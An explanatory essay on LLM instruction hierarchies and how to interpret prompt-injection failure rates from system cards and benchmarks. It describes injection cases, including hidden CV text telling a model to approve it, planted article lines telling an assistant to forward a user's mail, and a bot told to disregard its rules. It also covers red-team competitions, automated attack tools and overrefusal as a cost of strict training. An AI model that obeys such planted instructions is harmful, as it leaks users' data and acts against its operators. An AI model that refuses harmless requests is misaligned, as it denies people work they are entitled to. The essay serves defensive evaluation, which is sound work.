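# How Reliable an AI Model's Instruction Hierarchy Must Be, Given the Stakes and the Attacker

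## What an instruction hierarchy is and why it sometimes fails

A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes instructions in ordinary prose, usually from several parties. The company that makes the model sets general rules. A business that builds a product on the model adds its own, which customers normally never see. The user then asks for something, and to answer, the model may read web pages, emails or files written by strangers. Some of these texts will eventually conflict, so the company trains the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources by authority. When two sources conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one and disregard anything in the lower-ranked one that is incompatible with it.

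In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed ranking messages by their source, because models of the time often gave an application developer's text the same priority as text from strangers. They compared this to a computer on which every program runs in kernel mode, which lets code do anything. Their hierarchy had three ranks, and OpenAI, where they worked, later added a fourth. From most to least authority, the ranks are now system messages from the model's maker, developer messages from the business that builds the application, user messages from the person using it, and tool messages from any program the model calls, such as a search engine.

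OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) illustrates the hierarchy with a mathematics tutor. The developer tells the model to help without giving away the answer. The student gives the equation x² + 2x + 1 = 0 and asks for just the answer. If the model replies x = −1, it obeys the student and breaks the developer's rule. This is a hierarchy failure, in which a model follows a lower-ranked instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one. The model should instead factor the equation into (x + 1)(x + 1) = 0 and ask the student which value of x makes the product zero.

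*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) turns the rule into a procedure. It starts with B₀, the set of all responses the model could give, and takes the roles in order of rank. Each role's instructions define a set of acceptable responses, Cᵢ. If any remaining responses are in Cᵢ, the procedure keeps only those, so Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ. If none are, it ignores that role's instructions, so Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁. In the tutor's case, the developer's message leaves only replies that help without stating the answer. The student asks for a reply that states it, and none of the remaining replies do, so the procedure ignores the student's demand. If the student had asked for hints in Spanish, the sets would have overlapped, and the model should have given hints in Spanish.

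A model can break a rule without its instruction hierarchy failing. If a developer asks for exactly 200 words and gets 207, and nobody asked for a different length, the model has followed an instruction badly. Guo and colleagues designed their tasks to be easy so that a wrong reply would point to a mistake in ranking instructions rather than to the difficulty of the task.

Tool output ranks at the bottom of the hierarchy. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, tool outputs, attachments and quoted passages have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction gives them some. The Spec also places a "root" level of fixed rules above system messages, and no message can change those rules. OpenAI published an updated version in October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the update with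 the version it replaced and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". Anthropic, the maker of Claude, uses a similar set of "principals": Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its models, and end users.

### Learned priority and enforced priority

Both companies admit that their models fall short of these documents. OpenAI said in October 2026 that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) contains a similar warning about Claude. The shortfall comes from how a model acquires its hierarchy.

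On an ordinary computer, code checks permissions before opening a file. If the account lacks permission, the file won't open, however the request is worded. An LLM has no such check. The application joins all the messages into one long sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), with special tokens marking where each role's text begins. These markers are also input, and they help the model infer who is speaking, but nothing in the model's architecture prevents text in a tool message from influencing the output as strongly as text in a system message.

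Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a web form and the site's database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the input in a form that the database engine can never interpret as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that LLMs may never get an equivalent cure, because they only predict the next token and have no internal distinction between data and instructions. David C advises treating the model as "inherently confusable" and managing the risk that remains.

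Models learn to follow the hierarchy through training, with no separate check to enforce it. Wallace and colleagues split requests, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into pieces at different ranks and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. When instructions conflicted, they mostly trained it to answer as though the lower-ranked text were absent. Guo and colleagues use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a reward. An attacker model drafts a low-ranked message meant to make the model in training break a high-ranked rule, tries it, and revises it up to a fixed number of times. A short Python program then checks whether the reply from the model in training followed the rule. Such training makes failures rarer but does not eliminate them.

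A model has to judge case by case whether a lower-ranked request is compatible with its higher-ranked instructions, and it can err by refusing compatible requests or following incompatible ones. Teaching it to ignore everyone below the developer would be easier. Wallace and colleagues concede that such a model would be safe from prompt injection, but it would be much worse at following instructions, which is most of what people want it for. OpenAI lists overrefusal, the refusal of harmless requests, among the shortcuts that models learn when training rewards caution.

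Training gives an LLM only a tendency to follow the instruction hierarchy. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same conflict between instructions can be resolved differently on two runs. The probabilities also depend on the input. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) lists some of the influences that researchers have examined, including the type of constraint, the language of the instruction and the number of ranks.

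*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how instruction hierarchies fail inside the model. Suppose a system message requires an answer in English and the user asks for French. The model's score for each candidate first word is approximately a sum of contributions from different parts of the prompt, so a researcher can calculate how much the system message and the user's text each contributed. In a representative failure, the model's attention (the weights that govern how much each part of the prompt counts) fell mainly on the user's conflicting text, especially in the later layers of the network, and the higher-ranked instruction carried too little weight.

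That finding qualifies a common diagnosis, repeated in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), that LLMs lack any mechanism to enforce a priority ordering. They do lack one in the sense that an operating system enforces priorities. But a trained model has a tendency to favour higher-ranked instructions, which varies in strength and which an input can outweigh. Each input therefore has its own probability of adherence, and a single failure rate for a model is an average over some collection of inputs.

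### Accidents, direct injection and indirect injection

Guo and colleagues observe that lower-ranked text can work against higher-ranked rules maliciously or inadvertently. The inadvertent case is an accidental conflict, in which nobody is trying to subvert the model. OpenAI's 2025 Spec has two mild examples. In one, someone asks a recipe app for the latest sports news. In the other, the fictional Acme store's assistant has instructions to steer the conversation to Acme's products, and a shopper asks whether it can sell a competitor's product. Neither person can see the developer's message, and neither knows that it rules out their request.

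In a direct prompt injection, the user tries to override the system's or developer's instructions. The Spec's example is a customer who tells a car dealer's sales bot to disregard its instructions and sell a car for $1. A student who asks the tutor for the answer without knowing the rule against giving it conflicts with the rule by accident, while one who knows the rule and tells the model to forget it is attempting an injection. The two messages may differ by only a few words. The intention behind them matters mostly because only the second student is likely to come back with a better attempt after a refusal.

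In an indirect prompt injection, someone outside the conversation plants instructions in content that the model will read, and the victim is usually the user. David C gives the case of a recruiter whose software uses an LLM to score CVs, and a candidate whose CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. The planted text can also arrive in the user's own message. In another of the Spec's examples, a user copies a web article into the chat without noticing that its last lines ask the model to search the user's mail and forward what it finds. Because that request is in the user's message, it has the user's authority. Under the Spec, the model should notice that the request looks out of place and ask before acting. To do that, it has to judge where the text came from, which the role markers don't show.

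Jailbreaks aim to get past the safety behaviour trained into a model. Wallace and colleagues note that jailbreaks often don't conflict with any earlier instruction in the conversation. A jailbreak counts as a hierarchy failure only when the resulting behaviour breaks a higher-ranked instruction.

### When is "most of the time" good enough?

Suppose a model follows the lower-priority instruction in 1% of conflicts. That rate may be low enough for one product that further work isn't worthwhile, but high enough for another to be a reason not to launch. It depends on who writes the lower-priority instructions and what they can gain when the model follows them, which the percentage doesn't measure. Four hypothetical deployments show how much the answer can vary.

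A shop runs a chatbot with a brand persona. The developer's message gives it a name, a cheerful voice and an instruction not to mention other shops. It can only answer questions about products and has no access to orders, payments or customer records. Hardly anyone gains if it fails. A bored visitor might enjoy making it swear and posting the screenshot, or a rival might like to see it recommend the rival's goods. Most failures would be accidents in which the bot drops its cheerful voice or discusses a competitor, and they would result in a slightly worse conversation or, occasionally, some embarrassment.

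A second company's support bot can issue refunds of up to $50. The payment software enforces this cap by rejecting any larger refund, whatever the model requests. The developer's message sets out which complaints qualify, but the model applies those rules, so the decision to grant a refund depends on the model having learned to put the developer's instructions ahead of the customer's. Some customers might try to get $50 they aren't owed, and organised fraudsters might try to do so many times. Each wrongly granted refund costs the company at most $50, so the total loss depends on how often these attempts succeed.

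The mailbox assistant reads a person's e-mail and can send messages on that person's behalf. Wallace and colleagues opened their 2024 paper with an example in which a planted message gets such an assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Anyone who knows the user's address can send the model text, and many people could have a reason to, including fraudsters looking for bank details, business rivals and former partners. A failure can leak private data (data exfiltration) or send messages under the user's name, and both are hard to undo. It can also harm people who wrote to the user in confidence and never chose to rely on the assistant.

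Last, a software company gives a coding agent its credentials, the passwords and keys to its code, its servers and perhaps its customers' data. The agent reads a lot of text written by outsiders, including documentation, bug reports and other people's code. Here too, some of that text contains instructions the agent should follow. Under the 2025 Spec, a coding assistant should act on the README and AGENTS files that come with a project, since the user plainly means it to, but ignore malicious instructions in the same places. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a short, fixed list of ranks is too limiting for agents like this and proposes allowing any number of them. In one of its examples, a developer's configuration outranks both a file of agent skills and the user's message. Criminals who sell access or demand ransoms would want this agent to fail, and a hostile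 government might too. After a single successful attack, the company could lose its source code, its customers could lose their data, and the company could conceivably go out of business.

These cases differ in three ways that determine how reliable the instruction hierarchy must be in each. *Attacker motivation* is how much somebody wants the failure and what they would put into causing it; for the shop chatbot, there is almost none. *Retry cost* is the money, time and risk of getting caught that one more attempt involves. David C expects that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, and recommends watching for failed tool calls as an early sign. Such monitoring makes each extra attempt riskier. The *damage ceiling* is the most harm that one successful attack, or one whole campaign, can do, given what the model can reach and do. For a model that calls tools, David C puts it at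 the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. By that measure, the coding agent's ceiling is higher than the shop chatbot's, because the agent has the company's keys and the chatbot has no tools.

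## What a reported failure rate measures

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published three figures for the model's resistance to prompt injection. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones in OpenAI's own tests. In an outside test, which used attacks from competitions held by the security company Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time.

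Failure rates of 0.21% and 8.5% on indirect attacks can both be correct, even though they differ by a factor of forty. A failure rate depends on what the tester counts in the denominator and which inputs the tester chose. A company wondering whether 0.21% is low enough for its mailbox assistant needs to know both.

### Queries, attempts, scenarios and tasks

A *per-query* failure rate is the share of individual inputs on which the model fails. OpenAI's two internal figures are also per-query averages, but they give the share of inputs the model handles correctly. Security researchers more often report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that succeed.

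A failure rate *per attempt* is the share of the attacker's tries that succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Gray Swan competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Each attempt was one planted text, run once against one model. The agent could make several rounds of tool calls before it finished, so one attempt could involve several queries.

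A failure rate *per scenario* is the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeds. Each scenario fixes what the user asks for, where the attacker can plant text and which harmful action the attacker wants. Testers usually count a scenario as broken if any attempt succeeds, so the rate means little without the number of attempts. Attack success rate (ASR) at k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The 8.5% for Astra is an ASR at 15, averaged over scenarios.

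A rate *per task* is the share of jobs in which something goes wrong at least once. Suppose a coding agent reads 50 malicious files in one job, and each has a 0.1% chance of hijacking the agent. If the chances are independent, the agent finishes safely with probability 0.999⁵⁰, so about 4.9% of such jobs fail. Some researchers use "task" differently. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs a user's task with an attacker's task and counts the pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's.

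Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives attempt and scenario rates side by side. These are the results for the model with extended thinking switched on and the products' additional safeguards switched off:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (33%) |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7%) |
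| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 (9%) |

Attacks succeeded at about the same rate per attempt in coding and computer use, but the share of scenarios with at least one successful attack was more than four times higher in coding. The roughly 45 successful coding attacks were spread over 13 scenarios, while all 15 or so successes in computer use came from one. The average success rate of 0.54% for computer use therefore combines one scenario where about 7.5% of attempts worked with 13 where none of 2,600 did.

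The two rates can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added detectors that screen tool results for injections, the attempt rate in coding for another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. These changes are probably noise, but someone who saw only one rate would have concluded that the detectors helped or hurt, depending on which rate it was.

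A per-attempt failure rate depends on what counts as an attempt. In the Gray Swan competition, participants could see the model's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. Dziemian and colleagues count 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, which is 3.2%. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions instead would have given 12.8%.

### What counts as a failure

A failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its published ASR is 8.5% because only about half of those replies met the other criteria. Under this rule, an assistant that forwarded someone's inbox to a stranger and then mentioned it would have counted as having resisted. The rule is reasonable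 for a study of concealed attacks, but the owner of a mailbox assistant would want the higher figure, because it includes the leaks that the assistant disclosed.

Somebody or something also has to judge each response. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability α, and show how a judge's mistakes distort it:

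measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. They are mostly concerned with unfair comparisons between models, but the formula matters most when failures are rare. Suppose a model truly fails in 0.01% of cases, and the judge catches every failure but also flags 0.1% of harmless responses. The measured rate will be about 0.11%, and about ten in every eleven recorded failures will be false alarms. If the judge instead misses half of the real failures and raises no false alarms, the measured rate will be half the true rate. Where possible, testers therefore use a program to check whether the forbidden action took place, as Anthropic does in its browsing test.

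### How Astra's figures fit together

Gray Swan's test covers only indirect injection, so it has no figure to compare with the 99.99% for direct attacks. The figures to reconcile are 0.21% per query and 8.5% within 15 attempts.

Part of the gap arises because the 0.21% is measured per attempt and the 8.5% per scenario, with up to 15 attempts at each. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0021)¹⁵, or about 3.1%. If some scenarios were easier to break than others, the figure would be lower, because some of the successes would fall in scenarios that were already broken. The difference in units therefore explains less than half of the 8.5%. To reach 8.5% within 15 independent attempts, the average success rate per attempt would have to be at least 0.6%, nearly three times the internal rate.

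Differences between the attacks probably account for most of the rest. OpenAI trained Astra to resist its automated attacker, GPT-Red, and also uses GPT-Red in the internal evaluations. The outside test used 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan curated from its competitions, where people tried to break a range of leading models. A model can be very good at resisting the kind of attacker it trained against but somewhat worse at resisting others.

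A reported failure rate can depend heavily on which model the attacks had first beaten. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition against every model. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. The paper gives three failure rates for Claude Opus 4.5, all correct: 0.5% of competition attempts, 2.5% of the curated attacks, and 35% of scenarios (13 of 37).

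Results for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, vary just as widely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the version released to ChatGPT that August, reports a perfect score of 1.000 against known injections in connectors, the links between a model and services such as e-mail. In OpenAI's GPT-Red tests, the model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). On the Gray Swan attacks, its ASR at 15 was 27.0%. OpenAI has since retired the connector test because recent models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them.

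### One benchmark name, two tests

That 27.0% comes from OpenAI's system card for Astra. In Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, published six weeks earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol has an attack success rate of 20.0%. Both companies cite Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection (IPI) benchmark and allow 15 attempts.

Anthropic and OpenAI used different sets of attacks. Anthropic used 1,130 from the first quarter of 2026, covering 28 scenarios, and chose them because they worked on many models. OpenAI used 1,810, drawn from the first-quarter competition and another in April. The later attacks may have been harder to resist, or the added scenarios may have been easier to break.

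The safeguards may also differ. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards. It tested rivals' models through their public endpoints, where it couldn't tell whether the provider had added any. OpenAI tested a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" of Astra but doesn't specify the safeguards for Sol. It also warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions, so the two companies may have tested different versions of Sol. No published evidence distinguishes between these explanations.

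Claude Opus 5 has an ASR at 15 of 2.0% in Anthropic's card, and Astra has 8.5% in OpenAI's, but these rates come from different tests, so it is safer to compare each model with Sol in the same test. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's, and Astra's was a little under a third. That still favours Opus 5, but only if the two attack sets are about equally hard on every model, which they may not be. Anthropic, for example, excludes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from direct comparison because competition participants had attacked that model while producing the attacks, which puts it at a disadvantage.

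Chouldechova and colleagues found that one team had compared its jailbreak with a rival's using unequal numbers of responses. The team reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for the rival's. For its own method, it generated 392 responses to each harmful request and picked the most promising, while the rival method got one response per request. A jailbreak that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

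### Hard cases, ordinary traffic and determined attackers

Developers build most safety tests from difficult examples, since a test that every model passes doesn't help them improve the models. OpenAI builds its tests of harmful requests from real conversations that its existing models handled badly. It warns that the resulting error rates don't represent those on the average traffic a deployed model receives. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) therefore lists separate evaluations for "challenging" and "representative" prompts.

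The rate of hierarchy failures in ordinary traffic is roughly the share of inputs that contain a conflict, multiplied by the share of those conflicts that the model gets wrong. Suppose that one e-mail in 100,000 carries an injection and a mailbox assistant obeys 2% of them. The assistant will be hijacked, on average, once in every five million e-mails. A test made up entirely of injections would give a failure rate of 2%, which overstates the risk from an average e-mail by a factor of 100,000.

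To estimate how often a model fails in production, a tester needs a sample of production use. OpenAI approximated one for Astra by simulating its use on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, where Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This kind of sample suits accidental conflicts because the people who cause them aren't looking for the model's weak points, so future conflicts will probably resemble past ones.

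The overall failure rate of one in 100,000 is much less useful against an attacker, who chooses the input. For a person whose mailbox is being targeted, the risk from each malicious e-mail is 2%, and the millions of harmless messages in other people's inboxes don't reduce it. The overall rate also won't stay fixed, because more people will plant instructions if they hear that the assistant obeys them.

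A fixed set of hard attacks is closer to what an attacker would do, but it still makes the model look more reliable than it is. The attacks are already known, so a developer can train a model to resist them without making it safe from new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes attacks that were tailored to each defence and revised along the way. They got past 12 published defences, most of which had ASRs near zero in their original evaluations.

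Dziemian and colleagues argue that their rates are an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single planted message, because their participants could see the whole conversation that the message would interrupt and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Most real attackers know much less. But a more skilled attacker could still succeed more often. In OpenAI's own copy of the Gray Swan arena, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red broke 84% of scenarios, against 13% for human red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). The competition's rates are better read as what a few hundred people achieved in a few weeks with more information than most attackers have.

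The same test can therefore overstate how often a product will fail in ordinary use and understate how often it will fail against a determined attacker.

### What a clean result proves

Anthropic also ran its browsing test with auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards, which adds injection detectors and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Claude Opus 5 faced ten attempts in each of the 129 scenarios, and no attack succeeded. The true success rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation gives the highest rate that is plausible given this result.

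Suppose each of n independent trials fails with probability p. The probability of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck, so a clean run is evidence against large values of p. By convention, statisticians rule out any value that would have produced a result this good less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives, called the 95% upper bound, satisfies:

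(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and therefore:

p ≈ 3/n

This rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/129, or 2.3%, for 129 scenarios. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is therefore compatible with a system that an attacker could break within ten attempts in one of every 43 scenarios.

The true failure rate may be far below this bound, but small differences between good results deserve little weight. With the same safeguards, the older Claude Opus 4.8 failed in one of the 129 scenarios. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 129 would have no failures in a fresh set of 129 about 37% of the time, so the difference between one failure and none is weak evidence that the newer model is more reliable.

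Turned round, the rule gives the size of test that a claim requires:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Independent trials needed, all clean |
| --- | --- |
| Below 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3,000,000 |

A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If a tester ran 10,000 independent queries and saw one failure, the measured robustness would be 99.99%, the figure OpenAI gives for Astra on direct attacks, but the true failure rate could still be nearly 1 in 2,000.

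All of this assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations the claim is about. Anthropic curated its 129 browsing scenarios, partly to make sure the model would see each attack. The 2.3% therefore applies to a hypothetical larger population of scenarios chosen in the same way, not to the web as a whole.

### Near-duplicate attacks and effective sample size

The 1,290 attempts consisted of ten at each of the 129 scenarios. Using n = 1,290 in the rule of three would lower the bound from 2.3% to 0.23%, but the rule assumes that attempts are independent. Ten attempts at one scenario share a user request, a web page and a target action, so whatever made the first one fail is likely to affect the other nine. Anthropic's results without safeguards were strongly clustered. Attacks succeeded in only 11 of the 129 scenarios, but in those 11, more than 40% of attempts succeeded on average.

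Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this problem. If a sample of n comes in groups of m, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, the sample carries about as much information as this many independent trials:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, each attempt is new evidence and the effective sample size is 1,290. If ρ is 1, all ten attempts in a scenario always have the same outcome, and the effective sample size falls to 129. At ρ = 0.5 it is about 235, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate per attempt at 1.3%.

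Attacks can also be near-copies of one another across scenarios. He and colleagues investigated this in November 2026 using PISmith and RL-Hammer, two published tools that generate injections with reinforcement learning. They ran both tools against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 pairs of tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the pairs and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the model to resist each tool's successful attacks, and tested both copies against three kinds of attack that were absent from both copies' training.

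Training on PISmith's attacks, the larger collection, gave a weaker defence than training on RL-Hammer's in three of four comparisons. In one of these, which used reinforcement learning, the most effective of the three new attacks succeeded in 47.5% of test cases against the model trained on PISmith's attacks and in 27.5% against the one trained on RL-Hammer's. The other comparisons used another model or another training method.

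According to He and colleagues, the tools had probably found a few strategies and kept rewording them. To check this, the researchers grouped each tool's successful attacks by underlying strategy, in order of discovery, and scored from 0 to 1 how well the strategies found so far accounted for a separate set of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.2, and PISmith's stalled or fell after the first two of nine stages, although both tools kept producing successful attacks. A third tool, which the researchers had built to earn extra reward for unfamiliar strategies, reached about 0.6.

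The evidence for weaker defences is thin in places. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) points out that the rates of 47.5% and 27.5% represent 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of only 40, and that the researchers had picked those 40 because simple attacks already worked on them. In the other three comparisons, the gap was one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. The strategy scores support the claim of repetition more strongly, though they rely on a language model's judgement of what counts as the same strategy.

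The experiment was about training, but repetition weakens a test in the same way. A model that has learned to ignore one strategy will probably ignore a thousand rewordings of it, and those thousand successes are little evidence of how it would handle a strategy that isn't in the set. Large automated collections are especially likely to have this problem. According to *AutoPI* (2026), most earlier tools for generating injections optimise for success and for using few queries, but not for variety.

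People also write near-copies of the same attack. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates from their competition data, which left in attacks that differed by as little as one word. They later found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one participant, that together worked in 21 scenarios and on 9 models. They report an ASR of 4.82% for tool-using agents, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. That interval treats every attempt as separate evidence, but a small number of skilled people supplied a large share of the successes, across just 18 tool-use scenarios, so the real uncertainty must be considerably wider.

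Correlation between attacks can make a large test much less informative about very low failure rates. Suppose a developer runs 30,000 attacks without a failure, hoping to show a rate below 1 in 10,000, but the attacks are 300 rewordings each of 100 strategies. Even if the correlation ρ between rewordings of the same strategy is a modest 0.1, the effective sample is about 970 attacks, and the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 1 in 320.

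## Conflicts with no attacker: accidents and brand personas

A customer who asks the shop's chatbot whether another shop sells the same kettle for less runs into the ban on mentioning other shops, but didn't choose the question to exploit a weakness in the model. Accidental conflicts therefore arrive in much the same mix from one month to the next, and the shop can predict its failures by multiplication:

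expected failures = conversations × share with a conflict × failure rate on conflicts

Suppose the chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month, 2% of them contain a conflict, and the model gets 5% of those wrong. The shop should expect 100 failures a month. If the failures happen independently, the number will fall between about 80 and 120 in 19 months out of 20.

Most of those 100 failures cost the shop nothing. If the average cost per failure is 50 cents, the shop loses $50 a month, and cutting the failure rate from 5% to 1% would save it $40 a month, which is less than an hour of a developer's time costs.

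### How often models fail on ordinary conflicts

Early results were poor. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models pairs of formatting rules that no reply could satisfy together. For example, the system message might ask for at least ten sentences and the user for fewer than five. The models followed the system's rule in an average of 9.6% to 45.8% of cases, depending on the model, although they followed a single rule 74.8% to 90.8% of the time when nothing contradicted it. Telling a model that it must always follow the system's rule often raised its rate, but the best result was only 63.8%.

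*IH-Benchmark*, by researchers at the security company HiddenLayer, reports much higher scores. The researchers ran 32 model configurations five times each on 499 conflicts between system and user messages. On average, the models followed the system message's rule 84.6% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 98%, and the weakest model, GLM 4.7 Flash from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 56.4%.

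The difference between these two studies' results doesn't necessarily show rapid progress. GPT-4o, an older model, appears in both, and it averaged 40.8% in the first study and 79.9% on the formatting rules in the second. The researchers may have used different versions of GPT-4o, but much of a gap that wide probably comes from the tests. Geng and colleagues counted a reply as a failure if it tried to satisfy both sides, for example by adding a translation. Many system messages in IH-Benchmark also include an extra instruction to ignore attempts to override them.

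That extra wording raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2% on 99 matched conflicts, eliminating more than two-thirds of the failures. For a shop, adding a few sentences to the developer's message may be the easiest improvement.

The part of IH-Benchmark closest to an accident uses indirect requests. The system message might ban the word "example", and the user, without mentioning the ban, asks for a couple of examples. Models followed the system's rule 83.1% of the time on indirect requests and 85.8% on direct demands to break it. The difference is small and some models did better on indirect requests, but xAI's Grok 4.20, with reasoning switched on, scored 96.3% on direct demands and 86.3% on indirect requests. A customer who breaks a rule by accident can be harder for a model to handle than one who attacks it openly, perhaps because the model has to notice the conflict by itself.

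The failure rate also depends on the length of the conversation. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) told Google's Gemma 4 31B to answer only in English, inserted harmless exchanges, and then asked for a reply in French. Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time after one exchange and never after eight. In IH-Benchmark, where each conversation has a single user message, the same model followed at least 94% of formatting rules. The language test is an extreme case. Gemma did far better in Kariyappa and Suh's broader tests, but failures generally rose with conversation length there too.

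A published average is therefore a poor substitute for the shop's own. IH-Benchmark gives equal weight to each category of rule, and the researchers warn that it doesn't measure how frequent or severe incidents are in deployment. The shop can instead read a random sample of its own conversations. At the rates assumed above, a sample of 5,000 would contain about five failures. With so few, the true monthly number of failures could be anywhere from about 30 to 230, but that is precise enough for a problem that costs $50 a month.

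Reading the sample would probably also turn up ordinary mistakes, which happen even when no instructions conflict. The models in IH-Benchmark failed 3.4% of the system-user control scenarios, which contain no conflict. If the shop's traffic resembled those tests and only 2% of it contained a conflict, ordinary mistakes would outnumber hierarchy failures by about ten to one.

### What stricter adherence costs

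Training can make a model stricter. When Guo and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on their IH-Challenge tasks, its average score over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 on conflicts between system and user messages, but stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between system and developer messages. These last two tests use conversations from people who were trying to break earlier OpenAI models, so ordinary customers would probably cause fewer failures.

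The stricter model was also a little less pleasant to use. Its score on a measure of user preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. On questions representative of ChatGPT conversations, its win rate against an older model, o1, fell from 0.71 to 0.66. Its science and mathematics scores held steady. Guo and colleagues call the losses slight, and for most purposes they are. But they affect every conversation, while only the few that contain a conflict benefit from the stricter training.

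In the shop, cutting failures from 16% to 5% of the 2,000 monthly conflicts would prevent 220 failures. If the five-point drop in the win rate carried over to all 100,000 conversations, about 5,000 customers would get a somewhat worse answer. The stricter model is worth having only if a hierarchy failure costs the shop at least 23 times as much as a worse answer. A slip in tone almost certainly doesn't cost that much, though a promise of a refund that the shop doesn't offer might.

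This calculation assumes that the drop in quality is an unavoidable result of strictness, but part of it may come from the training material. Many of the training tasks require narrow, easily checked outputs, such as valid JSON or a reply without emoji, and training on those could plausibly make a model's prose duller. Better training might avoid some of the loss.

The second drawback, overrefusal, is harder to avoid. To discourage it, Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message describes as not confidential. When they left these tasks out, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score on harmless requests of this kind fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. If the shop gets as many of these requests as real conflicts, the stricter version would prevent another 32 failures a month but mishandle about 240 more harmless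 requests.

Checks around the model also helped less once the model had been trained. Repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the user's text, or having a second copy of the model rewrite the reply, made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust and reduced its capability only slightly. With the trained model, the same measures added little robustness and reduced capability more, and some made both worse.

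### Brand personas

A brand persona usually combines a tone of voice, limits on the topics the bot will discuss, and a ban on naming rivals. Models follow the last two relatively well. In *IH-Benchmark*, when system and user instructions conflicted, models complied with rules about permitted topics and attitudes 93.8% of the time on average, the highest rate of any category. They kept to a single permitted topic 97.1% of the time and avoided disparaging the brand 96.4% of the time. The other two rules in the category, avoiding a banned topic and not naming competitors, must therefore have averaged about 91%.

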